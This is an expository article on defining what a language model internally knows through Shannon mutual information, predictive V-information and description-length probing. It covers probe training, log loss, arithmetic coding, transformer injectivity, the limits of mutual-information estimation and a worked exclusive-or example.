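# Usable Information and Description Length as Definitions of What a Language Model Internally Knows

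## Hidden states, probes and the measurement of information in bits

Usable information and description length measure, in bits, how much a language model's internal activations reveal about some fact. Researchers need such measures to interpret probing experiments, in which a small classifier trained on the activations recovers an answer that the model's own output gets wrong. Both measures come from information theory and aim to replace the loose claim that a model "internally knows" something with a computable quantity.

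Suppose an experimenter asks a language model whether each of several thousand short statements is true. Half of them are, and the model answers correctly 70% of the time. The experimenter also records the model's activations as it processes each statement and trains a simple classifier on some of these recordings. The classifier then sorts the remaining statements into true and false with 90% accuracy. One could conclude that the model knows more than its answers show. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew a similar conclusion from three models in *Inside-Out*. A classifier on the activations ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably than the models' output probabilities did, with an average relative gap of 40%.

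In the invented case, though, the conclusion does not follow yet, because the classifier is a separate program and its success doesn't show whether any later part of the model uses the same pattern. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information that an internal state carries from the format of that information and the system's use of it. In one of the paper's examples, the signal leaving the retina carries information about which object is in view, but it needs much more processing before a simple decoder could identify the object. How much information can be extracted from a state therefore depends on the decoder.

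The classifier needed labelled examples to reach 90%, while the model answered without any. (Gekhman and colleagues used a training set of about 2,000 questions.) A classifier that reaches 90% after 50 examples is rather different evidence from one that needs 50,000, but both have the same accuracy.

The gap between a probe and a model's output also depends on how the experimenter reads the output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, ran a real experiment similar to the invented one, with a starker result. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 candidate conclusions followed from their premises. Half did. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%, while a linear classifier on its activations reached 89.8%. But the model computes a score for YES and a score for NO before it answers, and if one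 picks a valid and an invalid conclusion at random, the difference between the two scores is larger for the valid one about 89% of the time. Adjusting a single number, the cut-off on this difference, raised accuracy to 81%, so most of the classifier's apparent advantage was already available in the output scores. The two percentages in the invented example, 90% and 70%, are not enough to tell whether that gap would shrink in the same way.

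### From a prompt to a chosen token

The models in question are transformers, a neural-network design that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model first looks up a vector for each token. A stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. Each layer makes two additions: attention brings in material from other positions, and a feed-forward network works on each position separately. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer ℓ as a running sum:

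h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

The hidden state h(ℓ) is the vector of activations that the model computes at one layer and one token position. The experiments in *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) use Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. A prompt of 20 tokens produces 680 hidden states, or about 1.7 million numbers.

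Attention lets the hidden state at a position draw on earlier positions but not later ones. Experimenters therefore often use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which can draw on the whole statement. The model also generates its answer from the last position, after the final layer. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that information about a text early in the prompt can therefore affect the answer only through the positions that follow the text. Information can be easy to detect at one position and still not reach the position that produces the answer.

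At that last position the model rescales its final hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix with one row of weights per vocabulary token. The results are the logits, one score z for each token. A function known as the softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(token i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j), with the sum running over all tokens j

The software then picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token.

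Suppose the logits are 3 for "true" and 2 for "false". Ignoring all other tokens, the softmax gives "true" a probability of 0.73, and greedy decoding outputs "true". It would output the same word if the logits were 3 and 2.99, so the size of the difference can't be recovered from the output word.

Under greedy decoding, a two-way answer depends only on the difference between the two answer tokens' logits, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the rescaled final hidden state. The model's output therefore acts as a linear classifier on that hidden state. The model's general training sets this classifier's weights and cut-off without targeting the experimenter's question. An experimenter who trains a separate classifier can fit the weights and cut-off to that question, and can usually choose the layer as well.

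### Training and testing a probe

A probe is a predictor trained on frozen hidden states to recover a label that the experimenter has chosen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used linear probes on image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, which one can place at many points without disturbing what they measure. For a true/false label, the experimenter runs the model on each statement, saves the hidden state h at one layer and position, and pairs it with the correct label. Next comes the fitting of weights w and an offset b in

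p(true | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

so that the correct labels become as probable as possible. The language model's own parameters stay fixed throughout. Finally the experimenter applies the fitted probe to statements that played no part in the fitting. The settings in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) are typical: activations from the final token at a given layer, 1,000 training steps, 70% of each dataset for training and 30% for testing. (That probe leaves out b and centres the activations on their mean instead.)

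A probe needs to be tested on statements held out from training. With 2,560 numbers per hidden state, a linear probe can fit practically any assignment of labels to 2,000 statements, even a random one, so its accuracy on the training statements doesn't show that the hidden states encode the labels. Even a random split can overstate the probe's accuracy when statements share a template. Villuri and colleagues built their problems from 30 logical structures, trained on 29 and tested on the one left out, rotating through all 30.

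A held-out score is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. A good score need not reflect anything the network has learned. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to a digit-recognition network before any training, its random layers were enough to reduce the error from 8% to 2%. The text may also reveal the label. If the false statements in the invented case contained the word "not" more often, a word count would recover part of the label without a probe. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes interpreting every score relative to a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. A strong probe may also have learned the task by itself from its training labels, a tension that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues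 (2024) describe as inherent in the method in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

### Entropy, log loss and mutual information

Accuracy is a coarse measure because it counts correct predictions and ignores how confident the predictor was in each. Information theory offers a finer scale, measured in bits.

Entropy measures how uncertain a label is before anyone has looked at anything else. It goes back to 1948 and Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory. For a label Y that takes the value y with probability p(y),

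H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A balanced true/false label has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. If 90% of the statements were true, the entropy would be only 0.47 bits, because always guessing "true" would usually be right. The label's entropy does not depend on the size of the input. Alain and Bengio give the example of a savannah photograph that may or may not show a lion. Whether it shows one is at most 1 bit of information, however large the image file is.

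Log loss, also called cross-entropy, scores a predictor by the average, over examples, of minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. The loss on an example is 1 bit if that probability is 0.5, 0.15 bits if it is 0.9, and 3.32 bits if it is 0.1. The table shows the log loss for the invented case, assuming each predictor is equally confident in all its verdicts.

| Predictor, on a balanced label | Accuracy | Probability given to its own verdict | Log loss (bits) | Saving against 1 bit |
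|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Model's output | 70% | 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Model's output, overconfident | 70% | 0.95 | 1.348 | −0.348 |
| Probe | 90% | 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Probe, overconfident | 90% | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Log loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. A probe that is right 90% of the time but assigns probability 0.999 to every answer it gives does barely better than a coin flip, because each mistake adds about 10 bits of loss. An output that is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.95 does worse than a coin flip. Anyone who compares a probe with an output in log loss therefore has to decide whether to adjust the output's confidence first, since training has already adjusted the probe's.

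Mutual information is Shannon's measure of how far one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The last term is the entropy that remains in Y once X is known, averaged over the values of X. Suppose a probe classifies 1,000 statements, of which 500 are true. Let X be its verdict, "true" or "false", and Y the correct label. The probe classifies 450 of the true statements and 450 of the false ones correctly. Of the 500 statements it calls true, 450 are true, which leaves an entropy of 0.469 bits. The verdict "false" leaves the same entropy, so the mutual information between verdict and label is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The model's answers are right for 70% of the true statements and 70% of the false ones, 20 percentage points below the probe, and their mutual information with the label is 0.119 bits, less than a quarter of the probe's.

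That calculation was easy because a verdict has only two values. The mutual information between the label and the whole hidden state is harder to calculate because it depends on the true probability of the label given every possible vector of 2,560 numbers. It is the expected saving for a reader who knows all these probabilities and has unlimited computing power. No probe can beat that reader on average, because a probe's expected log loss on new examples is at least H(Y|X), so its expected saving is at most I(X;Y).

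One theorem about mutual information, the data-processing inequality, will be needed later. Suppose that someone computes T from X by any rule at all, deterministic or random, without any further access to Y. Then

I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

Computing on data cannot add mutual information. The two sides are equal when T keeps everything in X that bears on Y.

### A predictor is also a code

Log loss can also be read as the length of a message. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice has a list of hidden states with their labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. We assume for now that both also have the same trained probe.

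In arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, Alice starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For the first label, she divides it in proportion to the probe's probabilities and keeps the part that belongs to the correct label. She divides that part for the second label, and so on. Say the first three labels are true, true and false, and the probe gives "true" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. If "true" always takes the lower part, the interval shrinks to 0 to 0.9, then 0 to 0.72, then 0.216 to 0.72. Alice can send any number inside this last interval, such as one half, which in binary is 0.1, a single digit after the point. Bob, who knows that three labels are coming, makes the same divisions with the same probe and recovers each label from the part that contains the number.

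The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities given to the correct labels, here 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. Naming a number inside an interval takes about minus log₂ of its width in bits, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the length of the message is

−Σ log₂ p(correct label | hidden state)

This is the log loss, summed over the examples instead of averaged, so better predictions give shorter messages. According to *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), the method comes within two bits of this optimum for the whole sequence, ignoring rounding errors. Without a predictor, 1,000 balanced labels take 1,000 bits. They take about 469 bits with the 90% probe from the table, at a confidence of 0.9, and about 881 with the probabilities from the 70% output.

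Real observers have limits and do not start with a trained probe, and two families of definition take this into account. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced predictive V-information, which measures how much information a limited class of predictors can extract from a representation. Voita and Titov introduced description-length probing, which counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the representations but not the trained probe.

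## Why Shannon mutual information cannot define what a model knows

The most direct definition of what a model knows about a label is the mutual information between the model's hidden states and that label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) adopts this definition and describes probing as a way to estimate that mutual information. The definition is attractive because it doesn't depend on any particular probe. But the same paper gives a short proof that, under this definition, a model's representation of a sentence carries exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does.

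Let R be the representation (one hidden state or several) and Y the label. The expected saving of a probe q falls short of the mutual information by D(q), the number of extra bits the probe pays because its probabilities differ from the true ones:

H(Y) − log loss of q = I(R;Y) − D(q) ≤ I(R;Y)

(D(q) is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative.)

Every probe's saving is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. In the invented true/false case, the 90% probe saved 0.531 bits, so the hidden states carry at least 0.531 bits of information about whether the statements are true. If a larger probe saved 0.8 bits on the same hidden states, 0.531 would be a loose lower bound on the same mutual information.

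Pimentel and colleagues concluded that one should always use the best-performing probe, however complex. The usual advice was to keep probes simple, so that they reveal what the representation encodes and can't learn the task by themselves. Under the mutual-information definition, this distinction disappears. (They criticised control tasks, which use randomly assigned labels to see how much a probe can learn by itself, on related grounds.)

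### An invertible representation carries everything in the text

The proof assumes that the model gives every sentence S a different representation. It applies the data-processing inequality twice. The model computes R from S without any access to the label, so

I(R;Y) ≤ I(S;Y)

Since no two sentences share a representation, one could in principle write a table that lists every representation next to its sentence. Looking up R in this table recovers S. The table would be absurdly large, but the inequality allows computations of any size. Looking up a sentence is also a computation on R without access to the label, so

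I(S;Y) ≤ I(R;Y)

Both inequalities can hold only if the two quantities are equal.

This argument does not depend on training or on the choice of label. Suppose the text of each statement in the invented case determines whether it is true. Then the text and the hidden state each have the full 1 bit of mutual information with the statement's truth. By this measure, the model knows whether every statement is true, including the 30% it answers wrongly. A network with random weights knows just as much if it gives different statements different hidden states, and the list of tokens does too. The same holds for any other label that the text determines, such as whether a statement has an odd number of letters.

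The hidden state and the output also differ little in mutual information. Gemma 3 4B computes its logits by multiplying the rescaled hidden state, which has 2,560 numbers, by a matrix with far more than 2,560 rows. The rescaled hidden state can normally be recovered from the full set of logits, so both have the same mutual information with every label. Information is lost only when the software reduces the logits to a single word.

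Pimentel and colleagues accepted that, under their definition, looking for syntax in a model's representations makes no sense because the answer is known in advance. A perfect probe would give insights into the language but not the network.

### Multilingual BERT in eleven languages

They nevertheless ran the experiment, using the multilingual version of BERT, an earlier Google transformer in which every position can use the words both before and after it. One task was to identify each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on), and the other was to label the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object. The languages ranged from Czech, with over a million words of training data, to Marathi, with about 3,000.

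The main baseline was fastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. The experiments measured the gain, which is the information in BERT's representation minus that in the baseline. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural-network probes with different settings, kept the one with the lowest log loss on validation data, and measured its log loss on test data. The table gives part-of-speech results for four of the languages, in bits.

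| Language | Entropy of the label | Log loss with BERT | Log loss with fastText | Log loss with word identity only | Estimated gain of BERT over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and the largest gain, in Korean, was just under 9% of the label's entropy. BERT beat fastText in every language on grammatical relations, which depend more on context. That gain was largest in English, at 0.55 bits or about 12% of the entropy, and was below 5% in five languages.

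The negative gains look impossible. BERT's representation of a word in its sentence identifies the word, if the uniqueness assumption holds, so one can compute the fastText vector from it, and computing on data cannot add mutual information. But the experiment compares two probes, and each has its own shortfall D:

estimated gain = true gain − D(BERT probe) + D(fastText probe)

In Turkish the estimate is −0.13 bits, but the true gain cannot be negative. Sampling error aside, the BERT probe must therefore be at least 0.13 bits further from its best possible performance than the fastText probe is. A difference between two such estimates is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true gain.

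The "word identity only" column, from probes that received an arbitrary code for each word, is an even clearer case. If fastText gives different words different vectors, its vectors and these codes both identify the word and nothing else, so they have the same mutual information with the label. Yet in Tamil their log losses differ by 1.10 bits, ten times the difference between BERT and fastText. With arbitrary codes, a probe can only guess at words missing from its training data. The 1.10 bits measure the difference in how easily a probe can learn from each format, which mutual information leaves out by design.

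### Whether different prompts get different hidden states

All of this depends on the assumption that different inputs never share a representation. Pimentel and colleagues defended it by noting that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, which makes a coincidence infinitely unlikely. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. Attention and normalisation can both map different inputs to the same output, so a transformer might well give two different prompts the same representation.

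*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only models, in which no position draws on later ones, are almost surely injective, which means that different prompts always give different final hidden states at the last token. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between these states is a function of the model's parameters. If all the model's components are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point, then so is this function. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. The proof rules out the first case by constructing a parameter setting that separates the two prompts, for example by making an attention head at the last position attend almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ.

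If the initial parameters are drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, they then have probability zero of landing in the zero set. A finite vocabulary and a finite context length allow only finitely many pairs of prompts, so with probability one no pair collides at initialisation. Training preserves this because a gradient descent step can stretch and bend the parameter space, but cannot flatten a set with positive volume into one with no volume. After any finite number of steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, the trained parameters therefore still avoid collisions with probability one.

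The result covers models both before and after training, as the objection to mutual information requires. It doesn't cover BERT, so uniqueness is still only an assumption for that model.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in existing models. They compared the last-token hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than one millionth apart, and the closest two in the final layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. They found no collisions among the resulting pairs, which numbered more than 343 billion per model.

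These guarantees apply to a model whose parameters are real numbers, but computers round numbers. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, points out that the proof does not cover low-precision training or clipped updates. Von Strauss also found that rounding the hidden states of a Llama-3.1-8B model to 4 bits per number made them identical for 1,713 pairs of prompts, while rounding to 8 bits made none identical. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) identifies certain distinct sequences whose final hidden states get closer together as the sequences grow, until the difference is too small for the computer's number format to represent.

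Such cases limit the theorem, but they do not make Shannon mutual information an adequate definition of what a model knows. A collision removes information about a label only if the colliding prompts have different labels, and the tests found no collisions at ordinary precision.

### Recovering the prompt in practice

A hidden state can be unique to a prompt and still be hard to decode. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers a prompt from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the recorded hidden state. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. But it needs the hidden state at every position. The last hidden state alone is enough to recover the prompt in principle, though they left an efficient method for doing so to future work.

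Even when all positions are available, recovering the prompt can depend on how much computation the search uses. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on 10-token prompts to GPT-2. With limits of 600 optimisation steps and 100 candidates per token, it recovered 35% of the prompts exactly. This rose to 66.9% with limits of 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, and to 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. The mutual information between prompt and hidden states was the same in all three cases.

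Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained a decoder to reconstruct a whole text from only the last token's final hidden state, and counted a model as invertible only if the inverse could be found within about 96 hours on one older graphics processor. For texts of 512 tokens, decoders recovered 5% to 6% of the tokens from the hidden states of existing models, including a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. For texts of 16 tokens, they recovered 35% to 40%.

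He also compared small transformers with the same architecture but different training, again on 512 tokens. The decoder recovered 4.7% of the tokens from an untrained model, 5.0% from a model trained to predict the next token and 33.5% from one trained to reproduce its input. Like any probe's scores, these are lower bounds that a better decoder might raise for all three models. Still, if the three models are injective, as the theorem implies, their hidden states have identical mutual information with the text, even though a decoder with the same budget recovered about seven times as many tokens from the third model as from either of the others.

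### Estimating mutual information from samples

Shannon mutual information is also hard to measure. The simplest method is to count how often each label occurs with each hidden state. But if no two prompts share a hidden state, each vector in a sample of 2,000 statements occurs once, with one label. The counts then leave no uncertainty about the label, so the estimate is a full bit, even if the labels came from coin tosses.

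An estimator therefore has to assume some regularity, for instance that neighbouring vectors have similar labels. But a few thousand points in 2,560 dimensions have hardly any close neighbours. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) note that nearest-neighbour methods break easily in high dimensions. They compared these methods with estimators based on neural classifiers and on generative models, and found that each type beat the others on some kinds of data.

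Without assumptions about the data, large values are out of reach altogether. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that turns N samples into a lower bound and is right 99% of the time whatever the distribution. For N of at least 50, they proved that the bound will, at least 96% of the time, be no higher than

2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits

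With 2,000 samples, one can certify at most about 29 bits of mutual information. Certifying 300 bits would require more than 2¹⁴⁶ samples. Estimators that give up this guarantee can also be unreliable. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) showed that the variance of some neural estimators can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. In the paper's tests, existing estimators also violated basic properties such as the data-processing inequality.

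*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, 2025) found that neural estimators can still be reliable when a few underlying dimensions account for the dependence between the two variables. The number of samples needed then depends on those few dimensions, not on the length of the vectors. The limit of 29 bits hardly matters for a true/false label, which carries at most 1 bit, but it does matter for questions such as how much of a long text a hidden state retains.

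For a true/false label, probes give only a lower bound on the mutual information, so when one probe fails, a better one might still succeed. If the text determines the label, the theorem already gives the mutual information as 1 bit, without an experiment. To reach that figure by probing, the experimenter would need a probe that recovers the statement from the hidden state and then itself determines whether the statement is true. Its score would mostly measure what the probe had learned about the world.

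### Limiting the observer or pricing the extraction

Pimentel and Cotterell, who helped develop the original framework, soon revised it in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They called the earlier conclusion unintuitive and attributed it to the assumption that the true probabilities are known. Their alternative, Bayesian mutual information, measures what an agent with limited background knowledge and finite data can learn. Processing can help such an agent, so a representation can be more informative than the sentence it came from.

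Intervening on the network instead of just reading from it runs into the same problem. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm, match its variables to parts of the hidden states, swap those parts between inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the matching may use arbitrarily complex functions, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, including injectivity. In the paper's experiments, randomly initialised language models achieved a perfect match on a task of working out which person in a sentence receives something. As training progressed, simpler functions became enough for a perfect match, so trained and untrained networks differed in how complex the matching function had to be, much as the difference in Tamil was in how easily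 a probe could learn.

Pimentel and colleagues called for a rigorous account of "ease of extraction". Such an account can distinguish a trained network from a random one only if it limits what the observer can compute, as V-information does, or measures the effort that extraction takes, as description-length probing does.

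## Predictive V-information: what a limited predictor can extract

Xu and colleagues restrict the observer to a fixed set of predictors. Predictive V-information is the log loss of the best predictor in this set with no input, minus the log loss of the best one given the hidden state. If the 90% probe in the invented true/false case were the best linear probe, the hidden states would carry 0.531 bits of V-information for linear probes, even though their mutual information with the label is 1 bit.

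### Predictive families and the option of ignoring the input

A predictor f takes an input x and gives each possible label y a probability, written f[x](y). It must also give each label a probability, written f[∅](y), when it receives no input.

A set V of such predictors is a predictive family if the observer can always choose to ignore the input, a condition Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If a member of V returns certain probabilities for some input, V must also contain a member that returns those probabilities for every input and when given no input. Logistic regression meets this condition because, with all weights at zero, the offset b can produce any fixed probability between 0 and 1.

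Without this condition, the scores could be negative. Suppose V had a single member, which gives "true" a probability of 0.5 with no input and 0.99 given any hidden state. On a balanced label, its log loss is 1 bit without the hidden state and 3.33 bits with it, so the hidden state would carry −2.33 bits of information.

The opposite error is also possible. The only fixed guess a logistic probe without an offset can make is 0.5, which gives a log loss of 1 bit per statement even if 90% of the statements are true. If the probe's input is the number 1 for every statement, it can use that number as an offset and reduce its log loss to 0.47 bits, so a constant would seem to carry 0.53 bits of information about the label.

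In the definitions, E is the average over the distribution of inputs and labels, and "inf" is the infimum, the lowest value that members of V can reach or approach.

V-entropy: H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)], over all f in V

Conditional V-entropy: H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f[X](Y)], over all f in V

V-information: I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

For a probe, X is the hidden state and V is the family of all probes of a given kind, such as all settings of w and b in a logistic regression. This family can match the overall frequency of any true/false label, so the label's V-entropy equals its ordinary entropy.

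### Unlimited predictors and linear regression

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. A predictor's log loss exceeds H(Y|X) by its shortfall D, which is zero for the predictor that returns the true probabilities. V includes that predictor, so the conditional V-entropy is H(Y|X). By the same argument, the V-entropy is H(Y). V-information is therefore H(Y) − H(Y|X), which is I(X;Y).

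A much narrower family leads to a standard quantity from statistics. Suppose the label is a number, such as the length of a river in thousands of kilometres, and every predictor returns a Gaussian bell curve with a fixed variance of one half. The predictor can choose only the centre of the curve, which is a linear function of the hidden state or, without input, a constant. Its loss on one example is

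1.44 × (y − centre)² + 0.83 bits

Minimising the log loss is therefore the same as minimising the squared error. Without input, the best centre is the mean of the label, and the average squared error is the label's variance. With the hidden state, it is the variance that the best linear regression leaves unexplained. The constant 0.83 cancels, so

I_V(X → Y) = 1.44 × variance of Y × R²

where R² is the fraction of the variance that the regression explains. With a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.6, this is 0.87 bits.

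That figure depends on the unit of measurement. If the experimenter records the lengths in hundreds of kilometres, the variance is 100 times as large and the V-information is 87 bits, while the mutual information stays the same. V-information can exceed mutual information here because a bell curve of fixed width fits the overall distribution of lengths badly, which inflates the V-entropy. This can't happen with a family that matches the label's overall frequencies, as ordinary classification probes do. Their V-entropy is H(Y), and no predictor's log loss is below H(Y|X), so their V-information is at most the mutual information.

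### Computation can create V-information

V-information shares some properties with mutual information. It is never negative, because an observer who has the hidden state can ignore it and make the best fixed guess. It is zero when the hidden state is independent of the label. Among families that can match the label's frequencies, a larger family extracts at least as much information as any smaller family it contains.

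V-information, however, does not obey the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA, where anyone may know the encryption key but only the recipient has the decryption key. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could encrypt every possible message with the public key until one matched the intercepted text. The plain text and the encrypted text therefore have the same mutual information with any label, such as whether the message mentions an attack. But if V consists of ordinary language-processing models, they can predict the label from the plain text and hardly at all from the encrypted text. Decrypting the message raises the V-information from almost nothing, although it adds no mutual information.

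*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) compares a language model's processing to decryption. BERT cannot add to the mutual information between a sentence and a grammatical label, but its processing may make the label easier to predict. V-information measures this ease of prediction, so it does not imply that a trained network, a random network and a list of tokens all contain the same knowledge. The paper also extends V-information to measure what a representation adds to a baseline that the predictor already sees.

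V-information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other, whereas mutual information is symmetric. Modern cryptography depends on functions that seem to be easy to compute but practically impossible to invert. If h is such a function, efficient predictors can extract a great deal about h(X) from X but very little about X from h(X).

Xu and colleagues also tested V-information on videos of moving handwritten digits. In one version the digits move deterministically, so mutual information is the same for every pair of frames and can't be used to put them in order. With an image-generating neural network as the predictive family, V-information recovered the order for frames less than nine steps apart.

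*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Xu and colleagues did not explicitly prove either the asymmetry or the failure of the data-processing inequality. The encryption example also depends on the unproven assumption that the scheme is hard to break, but a much smaller example does not.

### Exclusive-or, worked in full

Let a and b be two independent fair bits, and let the label y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The two bits together determine the label, so they have 1 bit of mutual information with it. Neither bit alone gives any information about the label.

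A logistic predictor computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and assigns label 1 the probability 1 / (1 + e^−s). The table lists the scores for the four equally likely inputs. The last column gives the scores for a predictor that also takes the product ab as input.

| a | b | Label y | Score from a and b | Score from a, b and ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | c | −k |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | c + w₁ | k |
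| 0 | 1 | 1 | c + w₂ | k |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | c + w₁ + w₂ | −k |

Define the margin m as the score if the label is 1 and minus the score if the label is 0. The loss on one example is then log₂(1 + e^−m), which is small when the margin is large and positive. For the predictor that sees only a and b, the four margins add up to

−c + (c + w₁) + (c + w₂) − (c + w₁ + w₂) = 0

whatever the weights. The loss curve is convex, which means that the average loss over several margins is at least the loss at their average. The average margin is 0, where the loss is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. No logistic predictor can therefore have a log loss below 1 bit, and a fixed guess of 0.5 already achieves it. The V-information is exactly 0.

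Now add the product ab as a third input. Since y = a + b − 2ab, the predictor can use the score

s = k(2a + 2b − 4ab − 1)

which is k when the label is 1 and −k when it is 0. Every margin is k, so the log loss is log₂(1 + e^−k). With k = 1 the predictor saves 0.55 bits, with k = 3 it saves 0.93, and with k = 5 it saves 0.99. Larger weights bring the saving as close to 1 bit as one likes, but no finite weights reach it, which is why the definition uses an infimum. The V-information is 1 bit. The mutual information was 1 bit from the start, and the product could not add to it because anyone who has a and b can compute ab.

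The example also shows the asymmetry. Suppose a predictor of the same type (linear scores turned into probabilities by a softmax) has to guess the pair (a, b) from y. The four pairs are equally likely, so the entropy is 2 bits, and each value of y rules out two of them. The predictor can learn this, so the V-information is 1 bit from y to the pair, but 0 bits from the pair to y.

A logistic predictor can be more than 50% accurate even when the V-information is zero. With the score a + b − 0.5, the predictor is right on three of the four inputs, but it is overconfident on the fourth, so its log loss is 1.13 bits, worse than the 1 bit of a coin toss. If a second logistic predictor is trained only on the first one's yes-or-no answers, the V-information is 0.31 bits. Here, a computation as simple as rounding a score to yes or no creates usable information.

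A transformer could do something similar from layer to layer. If an early layer represents two facts separately and a later layer represents whether exactly one of them holds, a linear probe for the exclusive-or would fail on the early layer and succeed on the later one, although mutual information with the label would be the same at both layers. A hidden state can therefore contain information about the label even when the score for linear probes is zero. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out, a representation that encodes the label in a highly nonlinear form can have high mutual information but little linearly usable information.

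Xu and colleagues found a practical case of this in fairness research, where engineers train a representation so that an opposing network cannot recover a sensitive attribute such as gender. On three datasets, other types of network could still recover the attribute even though the type used in training could not.

### Estimating V-information from samples

The definitions refer to averages over the whole distribution, but an experimenter has only N labelled examples. The obvious estimate replaces each average with the average over the sample. Xu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error of this estimate is no more than

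4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

B limits how extreme the predictions can be, which matters because a single confident mistake can change the average loss considerably. If no predictor in V gives any label a probability below 1/1,024, B is 10 bits. The square root reflects sampling error, which shrinks as N grows, and δ sets the guarantee's confidence level.

R is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its members can fit noise. To calculate it, we give every example a random plus or minus sign and find the member of V whose log-probabilities match the signs most closely. R is the average strength of that match. For many families R also falls in proportion to 1/√N, but it stays large for a family that can memorise the whole sample. A linear probe with 2,560 unrestricted weights can memorise 2,000 training statements, so its estimated V-information on them would be close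 to 1 bit even if the labels came from coin tosses.

If the weights and inputs of a linear regression are bounded, the error bound depends on the lengths of the vectors but not on their number of dimensions. A high-dimensional hidden state is therefore not an obstacle in itself, though it is for estimators that look for near neighbours.

For typical probing experiments, though, the guarantee is too loose to use directly. With B at 10 bits, 2,000 statements and 95% confidence, the square-root term alone is 1.21 bits, more than a true/false label can carry. Reducing it to 0.05 bits would take about 1.2 million statements. Still, the theorem shows that for a family of limited complexity, the error shrinks steadily as the sample grows. By contrast, certifying a large mutual information without assumptions requires a sample that grows exponentially with the number of bits.

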